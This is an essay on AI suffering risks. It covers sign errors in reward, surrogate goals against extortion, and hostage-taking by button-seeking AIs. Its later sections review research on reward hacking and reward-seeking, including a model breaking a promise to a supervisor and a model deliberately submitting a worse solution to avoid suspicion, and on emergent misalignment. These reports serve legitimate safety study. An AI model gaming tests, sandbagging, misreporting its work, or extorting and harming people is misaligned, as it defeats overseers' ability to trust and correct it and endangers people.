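The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop the training, just as a worker at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line.

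The harm was trivial and required two reversals. A sign error in most other parts of a program would simply break it. For example, if developers reversed a bonus for exploring, the AI would stop trying new things and learn very little. Still, the incident shows that an error can leave a system's abilities intact but direct them toward the results people rate lowest. The model found these results because people had described them in their instructions.

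### Keeping away from −V

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that developers should stay far away from any design that a small error could turn into a torturer. He imagines that they have put an exact description of human values, V, into an AI but aren't certain that the AI will pursue it correctly. An AI that maximises V and one that maximises −V need the same knowledge and planning ability, and differ by a single sign.

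The table lists scores for three futures under two sets of values. Torture scores far below extinction under the full values, but the same as extinction under the coarse values.

| Future | Full values | Full values, reversed | Coarse values | Coarse values, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies quickly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torture for everyone | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

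Both AIs aim for the future in which people flourish if their goal has the right sign. If the sign is wrong, the AI with full values aims for torture, while the one with coarse values aims only to prevent flourishing. The AI with coarse values would probably kill everyone, since that takes less effort than keeping people alive to torture them.

Yudkowsky thinks a small change could make any AI powerful enough to save the world destroy it instead. For extinction, he thinks developers can do little more than try to prevent such errors, just as engineers try to prevent the errors that would make a calculator give −34 instead of 34 without worrying about how close the two designs are. He considers fates worse than death a much smaller target. Most simple goals lead an AI to kill people and use their atoms, and only an AI that specifically picks out very bad outcomes would do worse. Developers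 can therefore avoid all designs close to such an AI, and he thinks they should, even if the probability is already tiny.

He prefers to leave V out. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, so it wouldn't need a description of the worst ones. If it learned from examples, people could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". He also advises against building an early AI to work out all human values, because a system that can find the best outcomes can also find the worst.

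Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the essay with readers' comments, includes two good objections. One reader points out that an AI with coarse values has no preference between extinction and something worse, even when nothing has gone wrong, so it would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another doubts that an AI can learn what people value without learning what they hate, since learning that someone values being free of pain requires comparing that with being in pain. Any AI with a good world-model will know that people hate torture, so developers can at most keep this knowledge out of its goals.

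### Yudkowsky's decoy

Yudkowsky also considers a cheaper fix, which he rejects. Developers could add a second term, W, to the AI's utility function:

U = V + W.

W gives by far the worst score to a piece of paper with one particular meaningless number written on it. If a cosmic ray reversed the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to print the number instead of hurting anyone.

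He thinks the AI would remove the decoy. It would realise that nobody has any reason to write the number down except that W gives it a terrible score, so the surest way to prevent this would be to delete W from the goals it passes to its successors. He suggests that W could instead refer to something otherwise unimportant that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. Developers would then have to weight W carefully, or the AI would spend all its effort preventing this event and neglect V.

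In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann thinks the deletion problem may be solvable. An AI could commit to never changing its utility function again, for instance by valuing the function for its own sake. He admits that nobody knows how to implement such a commitment, and that it might prevent changes the AI later had good reason to make. He also suggests that an AI that chooses a policy in advance and keeps to it, instead of reconsidering at each step, could take threats against the decoy seriously without altering its goals.

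The decoy has another weakness, which a commitment would not fix. If an error reversed only V, the AI would maximise −V + W. It would avoid writing the number while doing everything people hate. Baumann mentions a different way to handle a complete reversal, proposed by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. It scores one excellent outcome at 1, another at −1, and everything else at 0. An AI that maximises this score produces the first outcome, and an AI that minimises it produces the second. The proposal needs some assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible. It also needs someone to specify two excellent outcomes, which is most of the original problem.

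### Reversing the sign of a button-seeker

If a sign error in Byrnes's design made each press deliver a reward of −1 instead of 1, the AI would come to dislike the sight of a press as quickly as it would otherwise have come to want it. An owner who then promised to press the button in return for an app would give the AI a reason not to build one. People press this button by hand and expect work in return, so they would probably notice the error within a few presses, whereas the OpenAI team's training ran overnight with nobody watching.

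If the AI's goal flipped sign after it had taken power, it would resemble the AI in Bostrom's example whose only goal is that a red button is never pressed. It would maximise −N, where N is the number of presses, so it would get its highest possible score, zero, if nobody ever pressed the button. It could melt the button down, and it might kill everyone who could build another. Torturing people would gain it nothing, because killing them would prevent presses at least as well. By contrast, an AI that maximised −V could always improve its score by adding another victim.

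A plain button-seeker's goal omits V, as Yudkowsky advised, but the AI also lacks the restraint he wanted in V's place. It would take a large change to make such an AI pursue −V, but it could very easily cause extinction.

Developers who tried to make the AI kinder could lose the first advantage. Suppose they gave it a utility function N + H, where N rewards button presses and H measures human welfare. If this worked, H would discourage the AI from harming people to get presses. If an error reversed H alone, the AI would maximise N − H, seeking both button presses and human misery. Adding H might still be worth the risk if it made extinction much less likely, but it would increase the s-risk from sign errors.

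### Near misses

An AI with nearly the right values can be worse than one that wants only paperclips. It might learn that people want humanity to survive and grow, but not that they care how their lives feel. It might then settle every star it could reach and keep people there in whatever conditions used the fewest resources. By Bostrom's cautious estimate, the local supercluster could hold 10²³ people. An AI that wanted only paperclips would kill everyone instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide lists research on designs that reduce near misses like this among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks.

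If an AI's goal is only that the button goes down, that goal is too far from human values to be a near miss. The goal that a person presses the button is closer, because it requires people to exist, though not to be happy or free. That requirement also makes it more dangerous, because it gives the AI a lasting reason to keep people captive.

Developers might try to reduce the suffering by training the AI to want a satisfied person to press the button. If the AI understood satisfaction as people do, its captives would at least be content. But in training it judges satisfaction from a video feed, so it might learn to want a smiling face instead. People forced to smile as they pressed, under threat of punishment, could be worse off than people forced only to press. They could also be better off, since an AI that wanted smiles might give them pleasant drugs. There is no general reason to expect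 a flaw in the AI's concept of satisfaction to cause pain, but the flaw would affect living people, whereas nobody would suffer from it if a robot pressed the button.

### A small extortion game

Threats can arise without a programming error. To see when a threat is worthwhile, suppose an extortionist demands resources from a guardian, an AI that cares about people, and says it will torture people if the guardian refuses. The table gives the extortionist's payoff first and the guardian's second.

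| What the extortionist does | Guardian gives in | Guardian refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatens, and carries out the threat after a refusal | 10, −10 | −2, −100 |
| Threatens, but is bluffing | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The resources are worth 10 to each side. Torturing people costs the extortionist 2 and is worth −100 to the guardian. If the guardian refuses with probability p, a genuine threat earns the extortionist

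10(1 − p) − 2p = 10 − 12p

on average, which is positive when p is below about 83%. In general, if the demand is worth G and carrying out the threat costs C, threatening pays when

p < G / (G + C).

When p is 80%, the extortionist still gains 0.4 on average, while the guardian loses 82 because four in five threats end in torture. Extortion can therefore be worthwhile for an agent that gains almost nothing from it, and refusing most of the time can be the worst policy for the victims.

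If the guardian always refuses and the extortionist knows this, the extortionist would lose 2 by making a genuine threat, so it makes none. But the guardian has to commit to this policy in advance and prove that it has. Once a believable threat arrives, the guardian loses 10 by giving in, or 100 by refusing if the extortionist follows through. Refusing has the lower expected loss only if the guardian thinks the extortionist is less than 10% likely to follow through.

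The extortionist has a similar problem. After a refusal, it would lose 2 and gain nothing by torturing people, so if it considered only the future it would give up. Everyone can work this out, so its threat is believable only if it binds itself to follow through. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AGI might rewrite its own utility function to get better at threatening others and resisting blackmail. If the extortionist made itself value punishing a refusal at 3, it would gain 3 − 2 = 1 by following through, which would make the threat believable. The guardian could likewise make itself value refusing. If both did this before either knew about the other, the extortionist would torture people, even though both had originally preferred the outcome with no threat. The paper notes that others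 would need to be able to observe such an AGI's utility function at least partly, since a change that nobody can see doesn't persuade anyone.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) look at this problem more generally in the introduction to *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, their series on the Center on Long-Term Risk website. They say that capable AIs will fail to avoid a conflict that is costly for us only in two circumstances. Either the conflict isn't costly by the AIs' own standards, meaning there is no outcome they would all prefer to it, or the AIs are capable enough to fight but not to avoid fighting. A sadist is an example of the first. The extortionist and the guardian are an example of the second, because both would prefer 0 to −2 or −100 and fail to get it only because neither can see the other's commitments.

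Very advanced AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, which should prevent most such failures. But the first AIs to threaten one another may not be that advanced, and inspection only helps if an AI can tell that the code it inspects is the code its opponent is running. Some promises would also be hard to keep even with perfect information. If the guardian grows stronger every year, the extortionist has reason to doubt that any agreement will last, and may prefer to use its threats while they still work.

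### Threats against a button-seeker

Surrogate goals make failed threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist follows through, the result is a metal sphere rather than a death. Yudkowsky's decoy, which he arrived at independently, is the same idea.

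To work, the surrogate should be rare enough not to interfere with ordinary life, and the extortionist must believe that the target really cares about it. Baumann also recommends a surrogate that can grow, for example by making larger spheres worse, because an extortionist who wants a stronger threat might otherwise add a death threat. Threatening the surrogate should also be about as attractive as threatening the original goal. Extortionists may ignore a less attractive surrogate or punish the target for adopting it, and they will make more threats if the surrogate is more attractive.

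The last condition is hard to meet because an extortionist knows things that the target doesn't. Baumann calls this a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it formally in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). Suppose that any extortionist would lose 4 units of utility by making the sphere. Some would lose 6 by torturing, because others would retaliate, and the rest would lose only 2. The first group would switch to threatening to make the sphere, but the second would go on threatening torture, and the target can't tell which group it is dealing with.

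*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on language models. In a typical scenario, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves a local market. The surrogate threat is to burn the $100 instead. The researchers wrote 101 such scenarios and measured whether a model responded to a threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary threat.

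They tried four methods. The first was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt, and the second was to fine-tune the model on its own responses to ordinary threats. In the third, the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation in a fresh context. The fourth was the same, but the model had extra training in translation. The fresh context is useful because a model that knows no real harm will follow might be less willing to give in, and the extortionist would then go back to real threats.

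Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, whereas the other two sometimes greatly changed the models' behaviour in unrelated situations. The results are encouraging for today's agents, though the fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is several years old, and the models could only give in or refuse. The experiments measure how the target responds, but they don't test whether an extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal or whether a much more capable AI would keep it.

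A button-seeker already has something like a surrogate goal. The worst thing anyone can do to it is stop the button from being pressed, so an extortionist would threaten to smash the button. If the AI refused, the extortionist would destroy only some plastic and wiring. The button has the disadvantage that Baumann warns of, since an extortionist can smash it only once. But a plain button-seeker doesn't care about people, so the extortionist couldn't add pressure by threatening them too.

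If the AI needed people to press its reward button, an extortionist could threaten to kill them. Carrying out the threat would be terrible for the captives but quick, and the extortionist would have no reason to torture them unless torture stopped them from pressing with less effort than killing them.

A surrogate goal doesn't protect the AI's owner. An extortionist who wants the owner's money can ignore the AI and threaten the owner's family. The surrogate goal helps only when the extortionist is trying to influence a decision that the AI makes.

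It can also be difficult to tell a threat from a trade. The owner in Byrnes's example will press the button if the AI earns him $1 billion, and a thief will return the stolen button for the same sum. Most people would call the first a trade and the second extortion, but in both cases the AI pays to get the button pressed. An AI that learned to refuse all such deals would be useless to its owner, but if it accepted them all, it would work for anyone who got hold of the button. Baumann considers reliable detection of threats an important unsolved problem.

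### Threats by a button-seeker

The danger is greater when the button-seeker makes the threats. Leaving V out of its goals no longer helps much, because it knows from its world-model what people hate, and those outcomes are the worst by the guardian's own values. In Yudkowsky's terms, the guardian supplies V and the button-seeker has a reason to minimise it, which it can do without wanting anyone to suffer.

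A button-seeking AI that is content with a robot's presses might still keep people alive, or simulate them, solely as hostages. Most of the conditions for mass captivity don't apply to such a threat. The AI needs enough computing power and an opponent who cares about the victims, but it doesn't have to want unlimited presses, settle distant stars or reject animated pressers.

On Bostrom's figures, computers around the Sun could run 10²⁵ minds at once. If an AI used all of them to carry out a threat for one hour, the victims would suffer for about 10²¹ person-years. That is roughly 300 million times the number of years all humans have lived so far, and about twice the estimate for wild vertebrates. The total is far below 10⁴⁰ but well above Byrnes's rough boundary of trillions. As before, this assumes that simulated people can suffer and that the guardian thinks so. A guardian who believed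 simulations could not suffer would not give in to protect them, and an extortionist who knew this would not bother to create them.

How much a button-seeker would gain from a threat depends on how safe it already is. An AI with a capped reward might get a total of about 91 if its button has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, or about 99 if the chance is 99.99%. Suppose a successful threat would bring this improvement and a failed one would start a war in which the AI lost everything. It should make the threat only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. An AI that wanted unlimited presses and could double its territory by extortion would accept any chance of failure below 50%. So a cap makes aggression much less attractive to an AI that is already secure.

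A cap on reward doesn't have the same effect on an AI that is about to lose. Suppose a guardian is attacking, and the button-seeker has a 10% chance of keeping its button, or 60% if it threatens the hostages. The threat would multiply its expected reward by six whether or not that reward has a cap. An AI with few other uses for its computing power would also lose little by carrying out such threats. If the gain when the target gives in (G) is 10, and the loss from carrying out the threat (C) falls from 2 to 0.1, the AI expects to gain from threatening until the chance of refusal reaches 99%, instead of 83%.

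On the other hand, a guardian could secure peace by giving up very little. Redwood Research names some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an AI motivation that is easy to satisfy, and defending and powering one button would take a negligible share of the resources of an AI that controlled a planet. Both sides would usually do better with such a deal than with a war. But a button-seeker that gave up its hostages would have to trust the guardian to protect the button forever, and a guardian that cared about people might not want to leave a dangerous AI running.

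Learning could make the danger worse, because credit assignment might make the AI value harm for its own sake if harming hostages repeatedly led to concessions and then to more button presses. Since the button-seeker keeps learning, this value should fade once harm stops bringing presses, unless the AI has altered itself to preserve it. The AI has a reason to do so, by Miller and colleagues' argument, because its threats are more believable if it sincerely wants to punish refusal. A button-seeker could therefore acquire a malicious goal that its training never gave it, though no one has worked out how likely this is.

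### One rival or many

If a single button-seeker has taken over and no one else has any power, it has nobody to extort. It may still threaten its pressers, but this is the captivity case again, and the AI's goal limits how large that can get. Byrnes seems to have this world in mind when he calls the s-risk very low, and the possibility of threats is no reason to disagree with him about it.

A button-seeker with one rival that cares about people could extort it by threatening hostages, but would have a good reason to stop after a final refusal, because harming the hostages would take resources and there would be no third party to impress. It could instead harm them gradually and offer to stop at any time, so that each day's suffering adds to the pressure on the rival to give in. This might go on until one side won, when the button-seeker would no longer have a reason to continue. A short war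 would not reach a trillion person-years of suffering with only a planet's worth of biological hostages, but could pass that in microseconds with simulated ones.

When there are many AIs, others can see whether an extortionist carries out its threat. Suppose that carrying it out costs the extortionist 2 and makes each onlooker 5 percentage points more likely to pay 10 when threatened later. Each onlooker then earns the extortionist an extra 0.5 on average, so carrying out the threat is profitable if there are more than four onlookers. An extortionist can also use the same hostages to pressure several guardians at once. If ten guardians all care about the same people and decide together, one threat that costs 2 could earn 100, and it is profitable unless they refuse more than 98% of the time.

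Baumann identified a problem for surrogate goals. If a person's relatives each adopt a different surrogate, an extortionist may still prefer to threaten the person's life, because that pressures the whole family. The relatives could choose their surrogates together so that shared concerns stay shared, but he sees no easy way to arrange this, and some relatives might gain by choosing differently.

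Guardians can also cooperate to stop extortion. If the ten jointly imposed a loss of 500 on anyone who carried out such a threat, making the threat would be worthwhile only when the chance of refusal was below about 17%. If they did manage to adopt a common surrogate goal, a button-seeker would have no objection to threatening that instead because, unlike a sadist, it doesn't care whether people suffer. Much of the s-risk from a button-seeker's threats therefore depends on how people design the other AIs.

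To estimate how much of the danger comes from the button, suppose nine AIs are indifferent to people and each has an independent 1% chance of carrying out a threat on an astronomical scale. The chance that at least one does is about 8.6%. If one of the nine is a button-seeker that never makes threats, the chance falls to 7.7%, and if the button-seeker is twice as likely as the others to carry one out, it rises to 9.6%. The 1% is invented, and the chances would not be independent because real AIs would react to one another. But a paperclip-maker could use the same hostages for the same purpose, and it would always have a use for more resources. Someone who expects many powerful AIs should worry a good deal more about threats than Byrnes's verdict suggests, and would have nearly as much reason to worry if nobody built a reward button.

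## Do AI systems trained on reward behave like the model?

Byrnes's low estimate of the s-risk assumes an AI that wants button presses and is otherwise indifferent to people. Nobody has built the brain-like AGI he has in mind, so we can't test his assumption directly. The closest evidence comes from language models, which learn to imitate human text and then go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. We can ask whether these models come to care about reward and what else they care about. An AI that wanted presses and had even a slight wish to hurt people would be much more dangerous than the one Byrnes describes, because it could act on that wish once it had all the presses it needed.

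### Turner's objection

Turner doubts that reward becomes what a trained agent wants. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a robot that puts rubbish in a bin, after which a person presses a reward button. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to act as it did, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Because the robot was attending to the rubbish and not the button, it becomes keener on tidying. If it later learns that the button causes the reward, it still has no reason to seize the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press it more, and a robot that cares about tidying would not want to become one that cares about pressing buttons instead.

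Quintin Pope, another researcher, writes in a footnote that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. So an AI could have a motive to take the button without wanting reward.

Turner rejects the common reply that training must eventually produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that collect a lot of it. He thinks the same reasoning would imply that people mainly aim to pass on their genes, since evolution selected them for doing so, yet few people have that as their main aim. And if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal that happens to be the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects, so the argument would equally imply that the agent wants to reach those. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods always end up with the policy that earns the most reward,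 but Turner points out that the conditions of these proofs don't hold in the real world, where a machine that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Byrnes thinks that Turner's argument and his own are both correct, because they describe different training. Turner's robot is thinking about rubbish when the reward arrives, whereas Byrnes's AI is watching someone press a button. The two AIs also differ in what they already value. Turner advises developers to keep the button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing the button would do, by which time it should have other values to protect. Byrnes's AI also understands buttons before its first reward, but its developers have switched off the drives that would have given it other values. Turner's essay therefore gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training on tasks would produce a button-seeker by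 accident, but little reason to doubt that developers could make one on purpose.

In 2022, Turner reasoned that an agent would form other goals before it had a concept of reward. He has since become less confident that this applies to language models. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers led a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model edited it in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

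### Cheating and reward-seeking

Models often cheat by finding an unintended way to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found this in every leading model it covered, most often in Grok 4 and least often in the Claude models. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially raised the rate. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the testing organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark.

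Byrnes expected in 2025 that companies would soon train this kind of dishonesty away without needing new ideas. These results suggest that he was too optimistic. But *Investigating reward hacking* reports that EleutherAI couldn't get high rates of cheating in any training run it could afford to study. Many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that a weak test missed.

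Cheating doesn't prove that a model cares about reward. The model may have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering how its work is scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the difference. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output.

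The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks which said that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = F₁ − F₂,

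where F₁ is how often the first copy used list comprehensions and F₂ is how often the second copy did. If the rates were 70% and 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the documents had merely reminded both copies that list comprehensions exist, both rates would rise equally and the gap would stay at zero. If the model sided with users, the gap would be negative. The researchers put the beliefs in by training because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt, or realise that the claim was part of a test.

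They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

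In a more worrying version of the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
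|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well. In another example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The researchers checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The grader gap of gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points after that training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that a cheating version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less. This matched Redwood's view that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the cheating less thoroughly.

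In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one reader objected that the o3 snapshots had received no safety training, and that a company leadership with a strong policy on quotation marks is hard to take seriously. Both objections are reasonable, but the same reader noted that the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b has had safety training and still leans towards the grader.

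The bigger difficulty is that the method doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, as a button-seeker values presses, or it might seek approval so that nobody modifies it. *Demand characteristics* offers an explanation that involves no bad goal. Models are trained on text about reward models and safety tests, so they try to work out what a test is looking for, much as volunteers in a psychology experiment do. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this habit because it earns high scores. On this account, a model that breaks its promise may have no goal that lasts beyond the test.

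Another case comes from Anthropic. According to Højmark and colleagues, the company's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles the indifference that Byrnes assumes, since the model seems to have cared about how its work would be judged and not about hurting anyone. But this is only one incident, and the model's motive is harder to establish than what it did.

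### What such an AI would work for

Even if a model does seek reward, it matters which reward it seeks. Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes several possibilities. A model might want the highest reward for its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. It might care only about the reward that follows a single action. Or it might want influence, meaning that the company keeps using it, even if it has to give up some reward.

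An AI that cares only about a short episode has little time to take over the world or hold anyone captive for centuries. An AI that treats its whole deployment as one episode may find a takeover worthwhile. Mallen suggests that developers could detect a desire for immediate reward with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI control of its reward inside a sealed system. An AI that wants reward now should accept if it believes the offer. One that wants influence would decline, because accepting might get it replaced. Developers who kept removing the models that accepted could therefore end up with models that hide what they want.

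Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that many of these AIs would also be so easy to satisfy that other AIs, or people trying to take power, could bribe them. Someone might even do this from outside the company that runs the AI.

For s-risk, this is a serious gap in the argument from indifference. A person who enjoyed others' pain could get a button-seeker to torture someone by offering it one press, the same reward it would accept for writing an app. The AI would refuse only if it expected the job to lose it presses later. People who wanted to prevent the torture could probably offer more presses than the sadist, since presses are easy to provide, as long as they knew about the offer and the AI trusted them to deliver. But an AI that cared at all about its victims would be harder to recruit.

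Mallen doesn't expect any real model to have just one of these motives. Some models may weight reward less when they think they are no longer in training. Suppose reward makes up 95% of an AI's motivation and other motives make up 5%, and the AI multiplies the weight on reward by its estimate of the chance that it is still in training. Once it is 99% sure that training is over, reward has a weight of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, while the other motives still have 0.05, over five times as much. An AI that had taken over would be in roughly this position. Whether its captives suffered might then depend on a motive that its developers had never noticed, because reward had always outweighed it.

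This applies less to a button-seeker, since a physical button still exists after training ends. But Mallen also thinks that goals such as "maximise reward" may not survive much reflection. These goals are mostly short-term, so any long-term goals the AI has are more likely to shape what it becomes. They also give little guidance in unfamiliar situations, such as when the AI fully controls the reward process or the stars.

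### When narrow training makes a model hostile

Some of a language model's other motives can be unpleasant. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that had already learned to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

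Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second comparison is more informative because the code had the same kind of flaws and only its apparent purpose differed. If the misaligned models had only learned to copy bad code, training on the requested code should have had the same effect. They seem instead to have learned something about what sort of assistant would slip flaws into a user's program without saying so.

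In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. Højmark and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training on open cheating increases bad behaviour on unrelated prompts, because models begin to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. "Inoculation prompting" partly remedies this by changing the training instructions so that cheating counts as what the developers asked for. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also concludes that reward hacking often spreads beyond the tasks on which a model learned it.

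Rewards that look harmless can change how a model treats people. The cheating models became hostile without being rewarded for hostility. If an owner pressed the reward button for apps that only appeared to work, an AI based on a language model might learn to be hostile to people as well as to fake apps.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only two became misaligned consistently when the training was repeated, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. The original result may have been partly luck, but the problem may also get worse with size, which would make it a greater concern for more capable models.

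In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training made models misaligned, but a small number of good examples then seemed to reverse this almost at once. Part of the apparent reversal came from superficial features of the training data. When the researchers evened these out without changing the meaning of the examples, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The researchers conclude that earlier demonstrations may have overestimated how robust this kind of misalignment is, though they don't deny that it exists.

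A single misalignment score also hides differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separately measures eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight models and thirteen training datasets. It compares each model with its own earlier version and excludes incompetent answers, since a model that has lost its ability to reason can give alarming answers without having become hostile. Two models with the same score on Betley and colleagues' original questions can differ across the eight behaviours. This matters for suffering risks because a model that gives reckless medical advice and one that expresses pleasure in insulting people might look equally misaligned, although only the second would suggest anything like cruelty.

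### Are the opposites of human values already there?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model has already learned. A language model has to predict what all sorts of people would write, including liars, bullies and torturers in fiction, so it needs some representation of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a representation of this kind inside the model.

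In related work, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow training. They could predict from this activity alone how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after the training. The pattern of misbehaviour therefore depended partly on how the model already represented each question, and not only on the insecure code.

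If this explanation is right, it weakens one of the best reasons to think a button-seeker is far from utility inversion. Byrnes's design keeps human values out of the AI's goal, as Yudkowsky advised. But a language model has learned in detail what people love and hate, and it uses the same network to store this knowledge and choose its words. Adding a reward button wouldn't remove the knowledge, and the fine-tuning experiments show that fairly little training can change whether a model expresses what people love or what they hate.

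Byrnes makes a similar distinction between the two kinds of AI, though for a different purpose. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that most people feel good when others approve of them, even when they only imagine the approval. He calls this drive "Approval Reward" and thinks it explains much of human kindness and respect for rules. Language models pick up some of this behaviour by imitating us. An AI that got its motives from reinforcement learning would show none of it unless programmers wrote the drive into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do.

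He traces the drive to what he calls a "compassion / spite circuit" in the brain, whose existence is still a hypothesis. We can represent the idea very roughly as

social reward = k × w,

where w is how well another person seems to feel. Someone with a positive k enjoys other people's happiness, and someone with a negative k enjoys their misery. A button-seeker built as Byrnes describes has k = 0, so it has no compassion, but an error that flips the sign would leave it at zero. A language model's k, if it has anything so simple, comes from human writing and may change with the character it is playing.

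It is therefore fairly safe to assume indifference in a brain-like AI whose developers have switched off its other drives, but much less safe to assume it in a language model with a reward button attached, which impatient developers might build instead.

### How would we recognise spite?

Giving a hostile answer is very different from wishing to make people suffer. A hypothetical test that offers a model two choices can illustrate what evidence of such a wish would look like.

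| Choice | Points for the model | Points for another person | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Harm | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An AI that cares only about its own points would share, because sharing earns it 5 points instead of 4. A kind AI would share too. A spiteful AI would give up a point to leave the other person with nothing, but so would an AI that wanted to score higher than others and didn't care how anyone felt.

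Mallen lists AIs like this among his possibilities, and some training methods could favour them. In these methods, a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If four attempts all score 1, the average is 1 and none of them has an advantage. If one attempt could somehow push the other three down to 0, the average would fall to 0.25 and its own advantage would rise from 0 to 0.75. Training would then reinforce the sabotage. This sabotage affects other attempts by the same model, and nobody has shown that the habit would extend to people. If it did, a button-seeker might start to treat someone else's loss as its own gain, which is closer to malice than anything in Byrnes's procedure.

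One harmful choice would therefore be weak evidence that an AI has a stable wish to cause suffering. Such a wish should show up when the AI's behavior isn't being scored, when acting on it requires giving up something else the AI wants, and in situations unlike the training data. It should also persist after further training on other things. The emergent misalignment experiments described here don't establish that their models had such a wish. The models gave bad answers to some questions and acceptable answers to others, and people chose the training data that caused the bad answers. An AI that caused an s-risk would have to pursue suffering consistently, through a very large number of decisions, for as long as it took.

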